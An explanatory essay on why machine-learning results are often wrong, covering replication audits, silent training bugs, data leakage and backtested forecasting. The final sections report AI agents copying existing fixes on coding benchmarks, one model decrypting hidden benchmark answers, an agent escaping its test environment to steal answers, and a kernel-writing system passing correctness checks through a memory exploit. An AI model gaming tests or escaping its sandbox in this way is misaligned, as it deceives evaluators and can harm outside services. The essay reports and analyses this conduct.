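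A broader attempt had more success. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) describes an effort to replicate 30 highly cited AI studies. The team dropped eight because it couldn't get the data or hardware. It fully reproduced six of the other 22 and partly reproduced five. It at least partly reproduced six of the seven studies whose original researchers had shared both code and data, compared with five of the 15 whose researchers had shared only data.

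*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) applies those two success rates to a decade of papers and estimates that the reproducible share rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Nobody reran the experiments in those papers, so the estimate depends on the original 22 and on how many researchers now share their code.

Neither figure is an error rate, since a replication can fail because the paper left out a detail, or succeed because it reruns the original code with the same mistake in it.

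### Numbers that can't all be right

Sometimes a reader can prove that a paper contains an error without running any code. Suppose a paper tests a program that looks for defects in 100 software files, 20 of them defective. The program finds 12 of the 20, and half of the files it flags are defective. It must have flagged 12 sound files and missed 8 defective ones, which makes 20 mistakes and an accuracy of 80%. If the paper reports an accuracy of 90%, at least one of its numbers is wrong.

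*The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) applied checks like this to 49 papers that its authors had already collected for a review. It found demonstrable errors in 22 of them (45%), according to *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026). Fazekas and Kovács found inconsistent numbers in about 30% of 100 highly cited papers on medical images.

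These rates include harmless typing errors but miss any bug that produces consistent numbers. If a scoring script extracted the wrong answers, for example, the figures in the paper would all still agree with each other.

Destefanis and colleagues also audited a random sample of 101 papers. They looked for nine kinds of issue, found 427 issues, and judged only one paper to have none. But some of these issues are incomplete reporting, which makes a study harder to trust but doesn't make its numbers wrong.

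### Counting mistakes with a language model

The largest count, *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), examined 2,500 papers from three leading machine learning venues using a checker built on GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI. The checker first looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text. In a second pass, it removed those it classified as false alarms.

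The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in all but 19 papers. The average for NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices don't fully explain the rise, because it also appeared when the checker read only the first ten pages of each paper.

The checker raises some false alarms and misses some real mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 of its reports by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To estimate how much it missed, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and it found 60%. If both rates held for all the papers, the true average would be 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60, or about 6.5 mistakes per paper. This estimate is rough because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and the hand-checked reports all came from papers in which the checker had flagged something potentially serious.

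Most of the mistakes were minor. More than half were in mathematics or formulas, and many of those were slips in notation. The checker flagged a potentially substantive mistake, one that could change a result or mislead a reader, in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue. In one paper, a single invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results. But minor and substantive mistakes are not always easy to tell apart. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the human reviewers called 86 substantive and the checker called 76 substantive, but they agreed on only 62 of these.

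The checker's main limitation in detecting silent bugs is that it read papers, not code. If a bug raises a score from 40% to 60%, the paper will report 60% in both the table and the text, and the checker will find nothing wrong.

Language models have also done worse on serious errors. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a 2025 test on errors serious enough to call for a published correction. No model found more than 21.1% of them or had a precision above 6.1%. In a 2026 test, the best models found 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their code.

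People who try to use a paper's code find problems that readers of the paper can't see. In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for complaints about 12,686 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, another leading conference. They found reports of reproducibility problems for 1,149 papers, or 9%. More than half of the 7,553 reports were in a category they call "silent wrong setup", which includes settings that don't match the ones in the paper. The true error rate is probably far higher than 9%, because some papers have no public code and others have code that hardly anyone has tried to run. But some of the complaints were due to the users' own mistakes.

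### Leakage across the sciences

Leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches the model, has the longest record of cases. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found it in 294 papers across 17 fields. The May 2024 version of their online list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, has 41 reviews covering 648 affected papers across 30 fields. The total grows whenever someone searches another field, so the increase doesn't show that leakage is becoming more common.

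For 20 of the 41 reviews, the list also gives the number of papers examined. Together, those reviews found leakage in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. The share ranged from 15% in a review of brain imaging to 100% in one of satellite imaging. One review of papers that predict court decisions contributed 156 of the 560, and without it the overall share would be 48%.

These shares are probably higher than the rate in machine learning as a whole, because a review that found no leakage would not be on the list. Kapoor and Narayanan also covered only research that uses machine learning to study something else, such as disease or war, and left out research that develops new methods.

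Kapoor and Narayanan examined papers on civil war prediction in detail. Four of them had reported that complex models predicted the outbreak of civil war better than logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method. All four had leakage, and once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression. They write that nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers.

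### Are surprising results wrong more often?

None of these counts separates surprising results from ordinary ones. The best-known data that make this distinction come from psychology. In 2015 a large group of psychologists published the results of repeating 100 experiments from three journals. Of the 97 that had originally found an effect, 35 produced a significant effect in the same direction when repeated. Effects rated more surprising tended to replicate less often, with a correlation of −0.24 between surprise and successful replication.

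Correlations range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship, so this one is modest. It is about what one would see if 48% of the less surprising half of the effects had replicated, compared with 24% of the more surprising half.

The correlation is also imprecise, since with 97 results the data are compatible with values from about −0.43 to −0.04. It was one of 65 correlations that the group calculated between features of the studies and measures of success, and it shrank to −0.11 when success was defined as the original effect falling within the replication's margin of error. A later reanalysis, *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, compared surprise with citation counts and the prestige of the researchers' institutions. Only surprise had a relatively strong relationship with replication, but even its Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses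 predict the data, did not clearly favour either hypothesis.

Replication is a noisy test of truth. Dolan (2026), in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*, reports that about half of the findings held up in newer work across the social sciences. But López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, analysed a project that repeated 274 effects and concluded that one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to settle whether a finding held up. If many results are misclassified, the true relationship with surprise could be stronger than −0.24.

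In psychology, a surprising effect isn't necessarily a large one. *Challenging the N-Heuristic* finds that larger effects replicated more often across the field's replication projects, with a correlation of 0.21. This makes sense if many false findings come from chance, which is less likely to produce a large effect than a small one, whereas a bug can easily produce either. The psychology data therefore support distrust of implausible claims, but they provide little evidence on whether a twenty-point gain on a benchmark is more likely to be an error than a two-point gain.

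Machine learning has nothing as systematic, but it has some striking cases. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers. Some of the papers had caused excitement by reporting that models got better at reasoning even when the rewards were random. In most of the seven, they found that the size of the improvement was unclear, because the papers reported much lower scores for the original models than the models' developers had published. In several cases the original model, when tested properly, did better than the trained model.

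Seven papers chosen partly because they were surprising can't show that surprising papers are worse than others. That would require checking seven unsurprising papers just as carefully. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested similar surprising claims, including one that training on a single example can work as well as training on a whole dataset. Many of the effects were real, so dismissing them as bugs would have been wrong, but they appeared only when the model was already good at the kind of task in question.

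### The results nobody publishes

The 80% rule of thumb applies to surprising results in a researcher's own work, before anyone else has seen them. No study has measured how many of those results are caused by bugs, and error rates in published papers can't substitute for that measurement.

Suppose a careful lab gets 100 surprising results, 80 of them caused by bugs. It catches 70 of those and publishes the other 30 results, of which 10, or a third, are wrong. A careless lab also gets 100 surprising results, but only 40 are caused by bugs. It catches 10 of those and publishes the other 90 results, of which 30, also a third, are wrong. Someone auditing the published results would find the same error rate at both labs, even though a new surprising result is twice as likely to come from a bug at the careful lab.

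A lab would have to keep a log to measure the rate directly. Before each run, the researcher would write down the expected score and a range that should contain the result nine times out of ten. Any result outside the range would count as a surprise. The researcher would need to set the range in advance and include abandoned runs in the log, because people remember dramatic bugs better than surprises that led nowhere.

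The lab would then run a fixed set of checks on every surprising result and on a random sample of unsurprising ones. Without that sample, the lab couldn't tell whether surprising results were more likely to contain bugs. It would also have to check both groups equally hard, since people who look harder at surprising results will find more bugs there even if bugs are equally common in both groups.

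Each entry would end with a cause: a bug, a design flaw, noise, a real effect or "unknown". Researchers would need to note when several entries had the same cause. One bad scoring script can spoil a dozen runs, and a lab might want to count that as one bug or as twelve surprises. They would also need to reopen old entries after a few months, because some of the "real effects" would have turned out not to be real.

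The checks would still miss some bugs. The lab could estimate how many by planting a few on purpose, as Bianchi and colleagues did with mistakes in papers. If the checks find three quarters of the planted bugs and 60 real bugs among 100 surprises, the true number is probably about 80. Even a small log would help narrow down the rate. If 40 out of 50 surprises were bugs, the long-run rate would probably lie between 67% and 89%, not counting any bugs the checks missed.

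### Is 80% about right?

The closest thing to such a log is Kohavi's recollection that about nine in ten suspicious results were invalid. His figure is close to 80%, but it is for website experiments and includes results that were invalid for reasons other than bugs.

By Bayes' rule, if one in ten of a lab's experiments has a bug, the 80% figure holds only if surprising results are 36 times as common in buggy experiments as in sound ones. If half have a bug, four times as common is enough. The leakage reviews make a rate near half believable for people new to machine learning, although they counted papers, not experiments. Nobody has measured how much more often buggy experiments produce surprises than sound ones do.

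The evidence is good enough to justify looking for a bug first, but not to show that the right figure is 80% rather than 50% or 90%. The figure probably also varies a lot within a single lab. It should be lower for a scoring script that ten colleagues have used for a year than for one the researcher wrote the night before.

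## How can training code be wrong and still appear to work?

A training program can contain a serious mistake and still produce a model that improves by the hour. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. For a language model, the loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 1% gives 4.6. At each step, the program computes a gradient for every weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises, and moves the weight the other way:

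new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Gradient descent lowers whatever loss the code computes, using whatever data and weights the code supplies. If the code computes the wrong loss or leaves out half the weights, the loss usually still goes down.

Suppose a model predicts house prices as a × rooms + b × floor area, and a bug keeps b at zero. Larger houses tend to have more rooms, so training raises a until most predictions are decent. The loss curve looks normal, and although the model is less accurate than it should be, the researcher has no correct run to compare it with. A language model has billions of weights, so training has many more ways to compensate for a bug.

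*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training programs. In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five recent models, and 32 of them were silent. At least 16 of the silent ones were in runs that passed the checks for stable training from start to finish.

### Common faults and their symptoms

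Because a language model predicts the next token, the code has to shift the targets by one position. If it doesn't, as in the off-by-one mistake that Karpathy mentions, the model can copy the answer and the loss falls suspiciously close to zero. Shifting twice is harder to notice. After "the cat" in "the cat sat on the mat", the model then has to predict "on" instead of "sat". That is more difficult but sometimes possible, so the loss still falls, from a higher starting point.

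Programmers can easily shift the targets twice because many libraries already shift them inside the loss function. The example code in *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024), an article about a different silent bug, shifts them once when it assembles the data and again when it computes the loss. The article describes the resulting loss curve as fairly smooth. Its comparisons between runs are still informative because every run has the same extra shift.

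A wrong attention mask can also let the model see the tokens it is supposed to predict. During training the model processes a whole text at once, and the mask stops each token from drawing on later ones. If the mask is missing, the loss drops towards zero, but the model writes nonsense when it generates text, because there are no later tokens to draw on. A milder bug can occur when a program packs several short documents into one sequence to save time. If the mask doesn't keep them apart, the model may draw on a football report when predicting the recipe that follows it. Most predictions barely change, so the loss looks normal.

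Another mask selects the tokens that count towards the loss. In one case Wen and colleagues found, the mask left out the token that ends a reply, so the model GLM-5.3-Flash was never trained to stop. In a 2024 talk, *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3*, Daniel Han of the software company Unsloth describes another cause of endless replies. Programs fill short texts up to a common length with a padding token, which the loss normally ignores. If the same token is used for padding and for ending a reply, the loss ignores the end token too.

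Training can also fail to update weights while the loss looks normal. In one run that Wen and colleagues examined, 92% of the sampled weights that a step should have changed kept their old values. The program stored weights in bf16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart. The learning rate was 0.000005, and the optimizer (the code that updates the weights) typically moves a weight by about that much, so the result rounded back to the old value, and only weights smaller than about 0.002 could change.

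A model can also recover from wrongly loaded weights, though that error should be easier to spot. In one framework, the code that loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b swapped the rows and columns of some weight matrices. The matrices were square, so they still fitted. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. Guessing evenly among 200,000 tokens would give a loss of 12.2, so the model was doing worse than that. Its loss then fell, and the run passed the stability checks, which did not test how high the loss was. Anyone who had written down an expected starting loss would have seen the problem at the first step.

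Some bugs take effect only after training. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes a case in which the code that saves a model left out some of its weights. The training curve was fine because the weights were still in memory, but anyone who loaded the saved file would get a different model. Loading an old checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved earlier in training) by mistake also gives the researcher the wrong model, and they may conclude that the last week of training achieved nothing.

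Another of their cases involves dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any one part. Dropout should be off during testing, but it stayed on in several models in Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library. As a result, the same model could get different scores on the same questions, which looks a lot like ordinary noise.

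### The gradient accumulation error

A fault that researchers publicized in 2024 affected many training programs. Large batches of text often don't fit in a GPU's memory, so programs process a batch in parts, add up the gradients and update the weights once. This method, called gradient accumulation, should give the same result as processing the whole batch together.

Suppose one part has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 4.0 and the other has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0. The correct average over all the tokens is

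(10 × 4.0 + 90 × 2.0) / 100 = 2.2

But many programs computed the mean of each part and then averaged the means:

(4.0 + 2.0) / 2 = 3.0

The gradients were wrong in the same way. Each token in the short part had 5% of the influence on the update and each token in the long part had about 0.56%, when every token should have had 1%, so a tenth of the text determined half the update.

The two calculations agree when every part has the same number of tokens, which helps explain why the error lasted. Atry, in *Sum loss instead of mean loss should be used*, reported it to the maintainers of Transformers well before they fixed it. One maintainer agreed with the description, but the maintainers said changing every model would break too much existing code. One expected little difference in practice. Another pointed out that automatic tests already compared training with and without gradient accumulation,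 but such a test can pass if its examples are all the same length. The report eventually became inactive.

According to *Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael Han, 2024), a researcher named Zhaofeng first found the error in 2021, and Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024. The Hans, who run Unsloth, reproduced it by training on batches of 16 texts split into different numbers of parts, and found that more parts gave a higher loss. More precise arithmetic hadn't removed this gap, although many people attributed it to rounding errors. When the Hans stopped dividing by the number of tokens in each part, the loss curves matched, which showed that the division had caused the gap.

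Their proof that the error always raises the loss depends on the assumption that long and short texts have the same total loss. If the short part in the example had a mean loss of 1.0 instead of 4.0, the faulty average would be 1.5 and the correct one 1.9. A researcher who expected the bug to show up as a suspiciously high loss could therefore miss it.

The fix was to count the tokens in all the parts first, then add up the losses and divide once by that count. Unsloth released its version on 15 October 2024. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) announced changes to Transformers the next day, including a way for users to supply their own loss functions. Training on several GPUs needs the same correction, because each GPU processes only its own share of the tokens.

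The Hans also compared the final weights with those from training on whole batches. The difference grew with the number of parts, and their correction made it more than ten times smaller. They didn't measure how much worse the faulty models were at any task, so the practical harm is less certain than the error.

Related faults soon appeared. In the forum thread *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?*, a user reported that Transformers 4.46.1, released after the fix, gave much higher losses with accumulation than without. Later, mmathew23, a programmer working on Unsloth, found that version 4.57 could scale the loss down twice for some models, so the loss for a batch split into four parts would be divided by 16 instead of 4. Hugging Face's current documentation, *Gradient accumulation*, warns that users who write a custom loss function must divide by the right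 number of tokens themselves.

### Random numbers that repeat

Programs that train image models often crop, flip or shift each picture at random to make the training data more varied. To save time, a data loader divides this work among several processes, called workers. In 2021 Tanel Pärnamaa pointed out that workers in PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, could all produce the same "random" numbers. Each worker began as a copy of the same program, and the copy included the state of the random number generator in NumPy, a separate library that many people used for the cropping and flipping.

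With eight workers, eight different pictures would get the same crop, and the next eight would share another. A run that should use 80,000 independent random choices would use only 10,000. The pictures are still varied enough to learn from, so the likely symptom is a slightly worse model.

Pärnamaa analysed thousands of public code repositories and found that the vast majority made this mistake. The analysis does not show how much the mistake hurt the models. Some programmers objected that the behaviour was a feature, not a bug, because programmers could set a separate seed for each worker. That distinction matters little to someone whose code has the problem, because the output contains no warning about it.

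### Faults in other people's code

Training can go wrong even when the researcher's own code is correct. Jiang and colleagues studied 88 silent training errors with known causes. User code caused 32% of them, and the frameworks it ran on caused another 32%. Most of the rest came from mathematical routines, hardware and compilers, which translate a program into faster code. The study probably overstates the share of library faults, since 70 of the 88 cases came from pages where people report problems with software such as PyTorch.

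One case involved PyTorch's compiler, which saves time by reusing code it has already translated. It relies on checks called guards to decide when it must translate again. One guard was missing, so if a program ran the model without computing gradients on one step, the compiler could keep using an unsuitable version, and the model stopped learning. A researcher who saw the loss go flat might easily have blamed the learning rate.

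In 2022, Hugging Face was training BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, on 384 GPUs. The program split most layers across several GPUs but kept a full copy of some small layers on each. A bug in DeepSpeed, a training library, limited the size of the gradients for those small layers on only one GPU, so the copies slowly drifted apart. Nobody noticed for ten days because each GPU kept working with its own copy and the loss looked healthy.

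The damage appears when someone merges the copies into a single model. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model and found that merging raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and 4.7% after 4,000. *TTrace* (2025) describes another bug in multi-GPU training, where the loss and gradient size stayed close to those of a correct run for many steps.

The chips can also be at fault. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes GPUs that silently corrupt calculations, sometimes only on particular training data. The Chinese technology company ByteDance dealt with 40 such incidents using a tool that repeats the suspicious computation with the original data. Artificial stress tests had missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. Unlike most software bugs, these faults may disappear when someone repeats the run on another machine.

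### Learning the rules of a correct run

Since the loss shows so little, Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, which checks whether a training program breaks rules that correct programs follow. It records correct runs of official example programs, including which functions run and how the weights change, then looks for rules that always hold in those records and works out when each rule applies. For instance, copies of a layer on different GPUs must have identical weights, but only if the program hasn't split that layer between them. TrainCheck can then apply these rules to other programs while they train.

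The team tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors that they had reproduced. It caught 18, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. It caught the BLOOM error at the third step of the reproduced run, instead of on the tenth day. Tools that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradients for anything unusual caught only two errors, both in models that had stopped learning entirely. TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs.

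With only 20 cases, TrainCheck's long-run detection rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, even if the cases were typical. It missed the weights that were never saved and a program that stopped too early because it miscounted its training steps. It also doesn't try to catch poorly chosen settings, such as too high a learning rate.

Wen and colleagues point out that tools like TrainCheck infer what correct training looks like from existing training code. When a framework adds a new model, every run may share the same mistake, so comparing one run with another can miss it. Amazon's system instead compares each part of training with something independent, such as the files the model's developers released. Of the 32 silent problems, 29 were first found by comparisons of this kind, and only one by running the whole training program and checking that it was stable.

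To check a training step, the system compares the framework's gradients, g, with gradients from the developers' own version of the model, g_ref:

s = size of (g − g_ref) / size of g_ref

If every gradient were eight times too large, s would be 7. Correct gradients also differ slightly because computers round numbers, so a step fails the check only when s is more than four times the measured noise. In runs with no known defect, s reached at most 3.44 times the noise, and in defective steps that failed the check, it was at least 4.35 times. These figures exclude any defective steps that passed, so they don't show how many faults are too small for the check to catch.

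## How does the answer leak into the test?

Leakage occurs when information about the test answers improperly reaches the model, its training or its developers. It can produce a false score even when the training code is correct. The score then partly measures how well the model can look up answers, and it usually falls on cases whose answers nobody knows yet.

### The main forms of leakage

The simplest leak is a duplicate, an example that appears in both the training data and the test data. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 photographs of moles, 100 of them cancerous. To give the model more cancers to learn from, the researcher makes eight extra copies of each cancerous photograph and then splits the collection at random into training and test data. Almost every cancerous photograph in the test data has a copy in the training data, so the model can label it correctly from memory, without having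 learned what cancer looks like. Splitting first and copying only the training photographs avoids the problem.

Near-duplicates can also leak the answer. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that used tissue images to predict gene mutations. The study was meant to show that the method works on new patients, but images of the same patients were in both the training and test data.

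Leakage can also happen when a researcher prepares all the data before splitting off a test set. Suppose 100 patients each have a disease or not, as if by coin toss, and the researcher has 10,000 irrelevant yes-or-no facts about each patient. The best of these facts will typically match the disease status of about 69 of the 100 patients by luck. If the researcher picks that fact first and then sets aside 20 patients as a test, it will match about 69% of them, because those 20 helped to select it. On new patients it would be right about half the time.

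A feature can also stand in for the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Most people who take these drugs already have the diagnosis, so the model would be of little use for a new patient.

In temporal leakage, the model gets data from after the event it has to predict. A bank might train a model to predict which loans will default, using each customer's current credit score. A default lowers the score, so a low score today may be a result of the default. The order of the training examples can cause the same problem. A model that has already learned who won an election can easily "predict" who won the primary before it.

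Answers can also leak in during pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of web text, because that text may include benchmark questions with their answers. Suppose a model can solve 40% of 1,000 problems without having seen the answers, but has memorized the answers to 300 of them. It will get those 300 right, plus 40% of the other 700, for a score of 58%. Cleaning the researcher's own data doesn't help, because the answers are already in the model's weights. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives this contamination as one reason for abandoning a popular coding benchmark that the company had released in 2024.

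Kapoor and Narayanan use "leakage" more broadly, to include test data that don't represent the cases of interest, such as data from an autism diagnosis study that left out borderline cases. Such data also inflate the score, but no answers reach the model, so checking for leaked answers would not reveal the problem.

### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan's study of civil war prediction, in which complex models lost their advantage over logistic regression, shows how two of these forms work. They narrowed 124 papers down to 12 that predicted civil war, tested the model on separate data, and shared all their code and data. They found errors in four of the 12, the only four that claimed complex models did better.

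Three of the four errors involved missing values. Historical data on countries have many gaps, and researchers often fill them with estimates, a step called imputation. Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) filled the gaps in the training and test data together. Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) wrongly reused an already imputed dataset.

A filled-in number can give away the answer. For example, if a country's oil exports are missing for a year in which war broke out, and the program estimates them from other years with wars, the estimate is itself a hint that there was a war. Complex models are probably better at picking up such hints than logistic regression, which would explain why they gained more from the error.

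In the fourth paper, Kaufman and colleagues (2019) used variables that were stand-ins for civil war itself and achieved nearly perfect accuracy. That accuracy should have been a warning sign, because the outbreak of a war depends on many things that no dataset records.

The corrections removed the complex models' lead in three of the papers. In Wang's paper, the lead fell from 0.14 to 0.01. These figures are differences in AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with a war than to one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

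This is also some evidence that surprising results are wrong more often. If errors were unrelated to a paper's claims, the four errors would fall on exactly those four papers one time in 495. The sample is small, though, and errors that produced ordinary results may have been harder to notice.

### The superhuman forecaster

Forecasting is especially prone to temporal leakage. The cleanest way to test a forecaster is to ask about the future and wait, but that can take months or years. Researchers often use backtesting instead. They ask a model about events that have already happened and try to limit it to what people knew beforehand.

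Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used backtesting to support the striking claim in their paper's title, *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*. The team, which works with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, built a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bot searches for news articles, lists reasons for and against an outcome, and gives a probability. On 177 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the site's crowd of human forecasters. To prevent leakage, the team relied on the October 2023 cutoff of GPT-4o's training data and restricted the bot to articles published before a certain date.

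Critics doubted that the date restriction worked. One commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a copy of the announcement on the forum LessWrong, knew of no search engine with a truly reliable date cutoff. Even a correctly dated page may have a sidebar with later headlines. The commenter wanted to see forecasts of events that had not happened yet before believing that a bot could beat Metaculus. FutureSearch argued in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* that this paper and three similar ones had misled the public. It sells AI forecasting and disclosed that a simple superhuman bot would make much of its work obsolete.

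A few leaks would have been enough to produce the result. If the bot could get 145 of the 177 questions (82%) right without leaks, and leaked articles revealed the answers to ten of the other 32, its accuracy would rise to 87.6%. Its reported lead over the crowd was only about one question.

According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), Phan and colleagues' system also had a filter that discarded articles obviously containing later information. This partly answers the objection, but such a filter misses some leaks, and it can make the bot look better even when it catches one. Suppose an article wrongly suggested that a bill would pass, and the newspaper updated it after the bill failed. The filter removes the article, so the bot never sees the misleading version that human forecasters had to deal with.

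Phan and colleagues also used "superhuman" in a limited sense, to mean roughly as accurate as a crowd, not better in every respect. They acknowledged that the bot did poorly on very recent events and was sometimes inconsistent. For example, a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten asked the bot about the 2024 US presidential election beforehand, and it gave Donald Trump a 53% chance of winning and Kamala Harris 65%, which adds up to 118%.

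Paleka and colleagues found problems with backtesting that affect far more than one bot. When they restricted a search to January–September 2024, it returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. Their search for "jan 6", limited to results from before 2020, returned pages about US politics, even though the date only became strongly associated with politics after the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Those pages may really have been old, but the search engine probably ranked them highly because of the attack.

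A model's training data may also extend past its official cutoff. When Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 that its knowledge ran to November 2023, it correctly gave 15 November as the date Joe Biden met Xi Jinping. The answer may have been a guess, since the press had already discussed a November meeting, but it casts doubt on the cutoff that Phan and colleagues relied on.

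Sometimes a model can infer the answer from the fact that a question is in the test. Suppose that in 2021 someone asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100, and a researcher uses the question to test a model in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the researcher could know the answer by 2025 only if it was no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10% in another had this flaw.

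A model can also match human forecasters by copying them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites a test in which the forecasts of GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment's business is human forecasting, so it has an interest in the dispute. Still, if a model mostly repeats the market price, matching the market is weak evidence of its own ability.

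Paleka and colleagues write that they have no proof that these problems would lower the reported scores, but they argue that the scores are hard to trust while such shortcuts are available. *ForecastBench* (Tetlock, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of these shortcuts by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. This prevents outcomes from leaking, though a model can still copy the crowd's forecasts.

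### Coding agents that look up the fix

An AI agent is a model that can run programs, open files and often browse the web. It may find answers during the test even if its training data contain none, for example because the benchmark is newer than the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this "solution contamination".

SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks that ask agents to fix real bugs from public software projects. Programmers fixed those bugs long ago, and the fixes are still online. The agent's copy of the project may also contain them, because programmers usually keep a project's full history with a tool called git. An agent can search that history for a later change that mentions the bug and copy it, which a programmer dealing with a new bug can't do.

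In 2025, CAISI reviewed records of its own tests and found few cases in which newer code had helped a model solve a task. OpenAI's o3 had used it to solve two of 498 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had opened later changes in the code's history, but never the fix it was supposed to write.

The problem was much bigger in newer models. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports tests by Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. Cursor had a model read 731 records of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of the benchmark. The model reading the records was not told which attempts had succeeded. It judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from finding the existing fix. The agent usually found the fix on the web, and it searched the git history in 9% of all attempts.

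Cursor then deleted the history before each test and blocked nearly all internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

Opus 4.8's score dropped less than the amount of copying might suggest. Out of 100 tasks, it originally solved about 87, including about 55 with a fix it had found. Without access to the fixes, it solved 14 fewer, so it could probably have solved about 41 of those 55 by itself. This estimate is rough because blocking the internet may also have removed legitimate help. Even the lower scores are flawed because some of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, about 30% according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026).

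Leakage can also change which model scores higher. The table shows some of Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. Model names include the reasoning setting where Cursor gives one.

| Model | Normal access | History and web restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% |
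| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Composer 2.5 scores almost three points higher than Opus 4.6 with normal access, but more than four points lower with restricted access. None of the original scores looks obviously wrong. Reading the records of what the agents did showed how they got those scores.

Those records also show how a small detail can reveal that a task is old. One agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug using a copy of the program already installed on the test computer. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had fixed the bug, and went looking for the fix.

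Benchmark designers have closed some of these routes. SWE-bench now removes later git history from its test environments, although Cursor's copies were older than that change. Blocking the web is harder. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the AI company Poolside reports that it tried to block GitHub, where most of these projects are stored, and found this "trickier in practice". Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that benchmark rankings should come with leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

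Agents can also find answers that someone has tried to hide. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web research benchmark and decrypted its answers. PentesterLab (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face to steal benchmark answers.

### A hundred times faster

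In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write faster kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a GPU. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system succeeded on 186 of 250 tasks from the KernelBench benchmark, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks and speedups of 50 times or more for some operations.

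Within days, outsiders found something wrong. One user measured a threefold slowdown, according to *Sakana walks back claims*. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, pointed to an error in the code and said that Sakana had run its speed test twice with "wildly different results", which should have made the team stop and think.

Sakana then admitted that its system had avoided the correctness check in some cases by exploiting how the test used memory. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains how this kind of exploit works. The test first runs a trusted version of the operation, which leaves the right answer in the GPU's memory. It then runs the new kernel and reads the result from the same place. A kernel that does nothing leaves the old answer there, so it passes the check and runs extremely fast.

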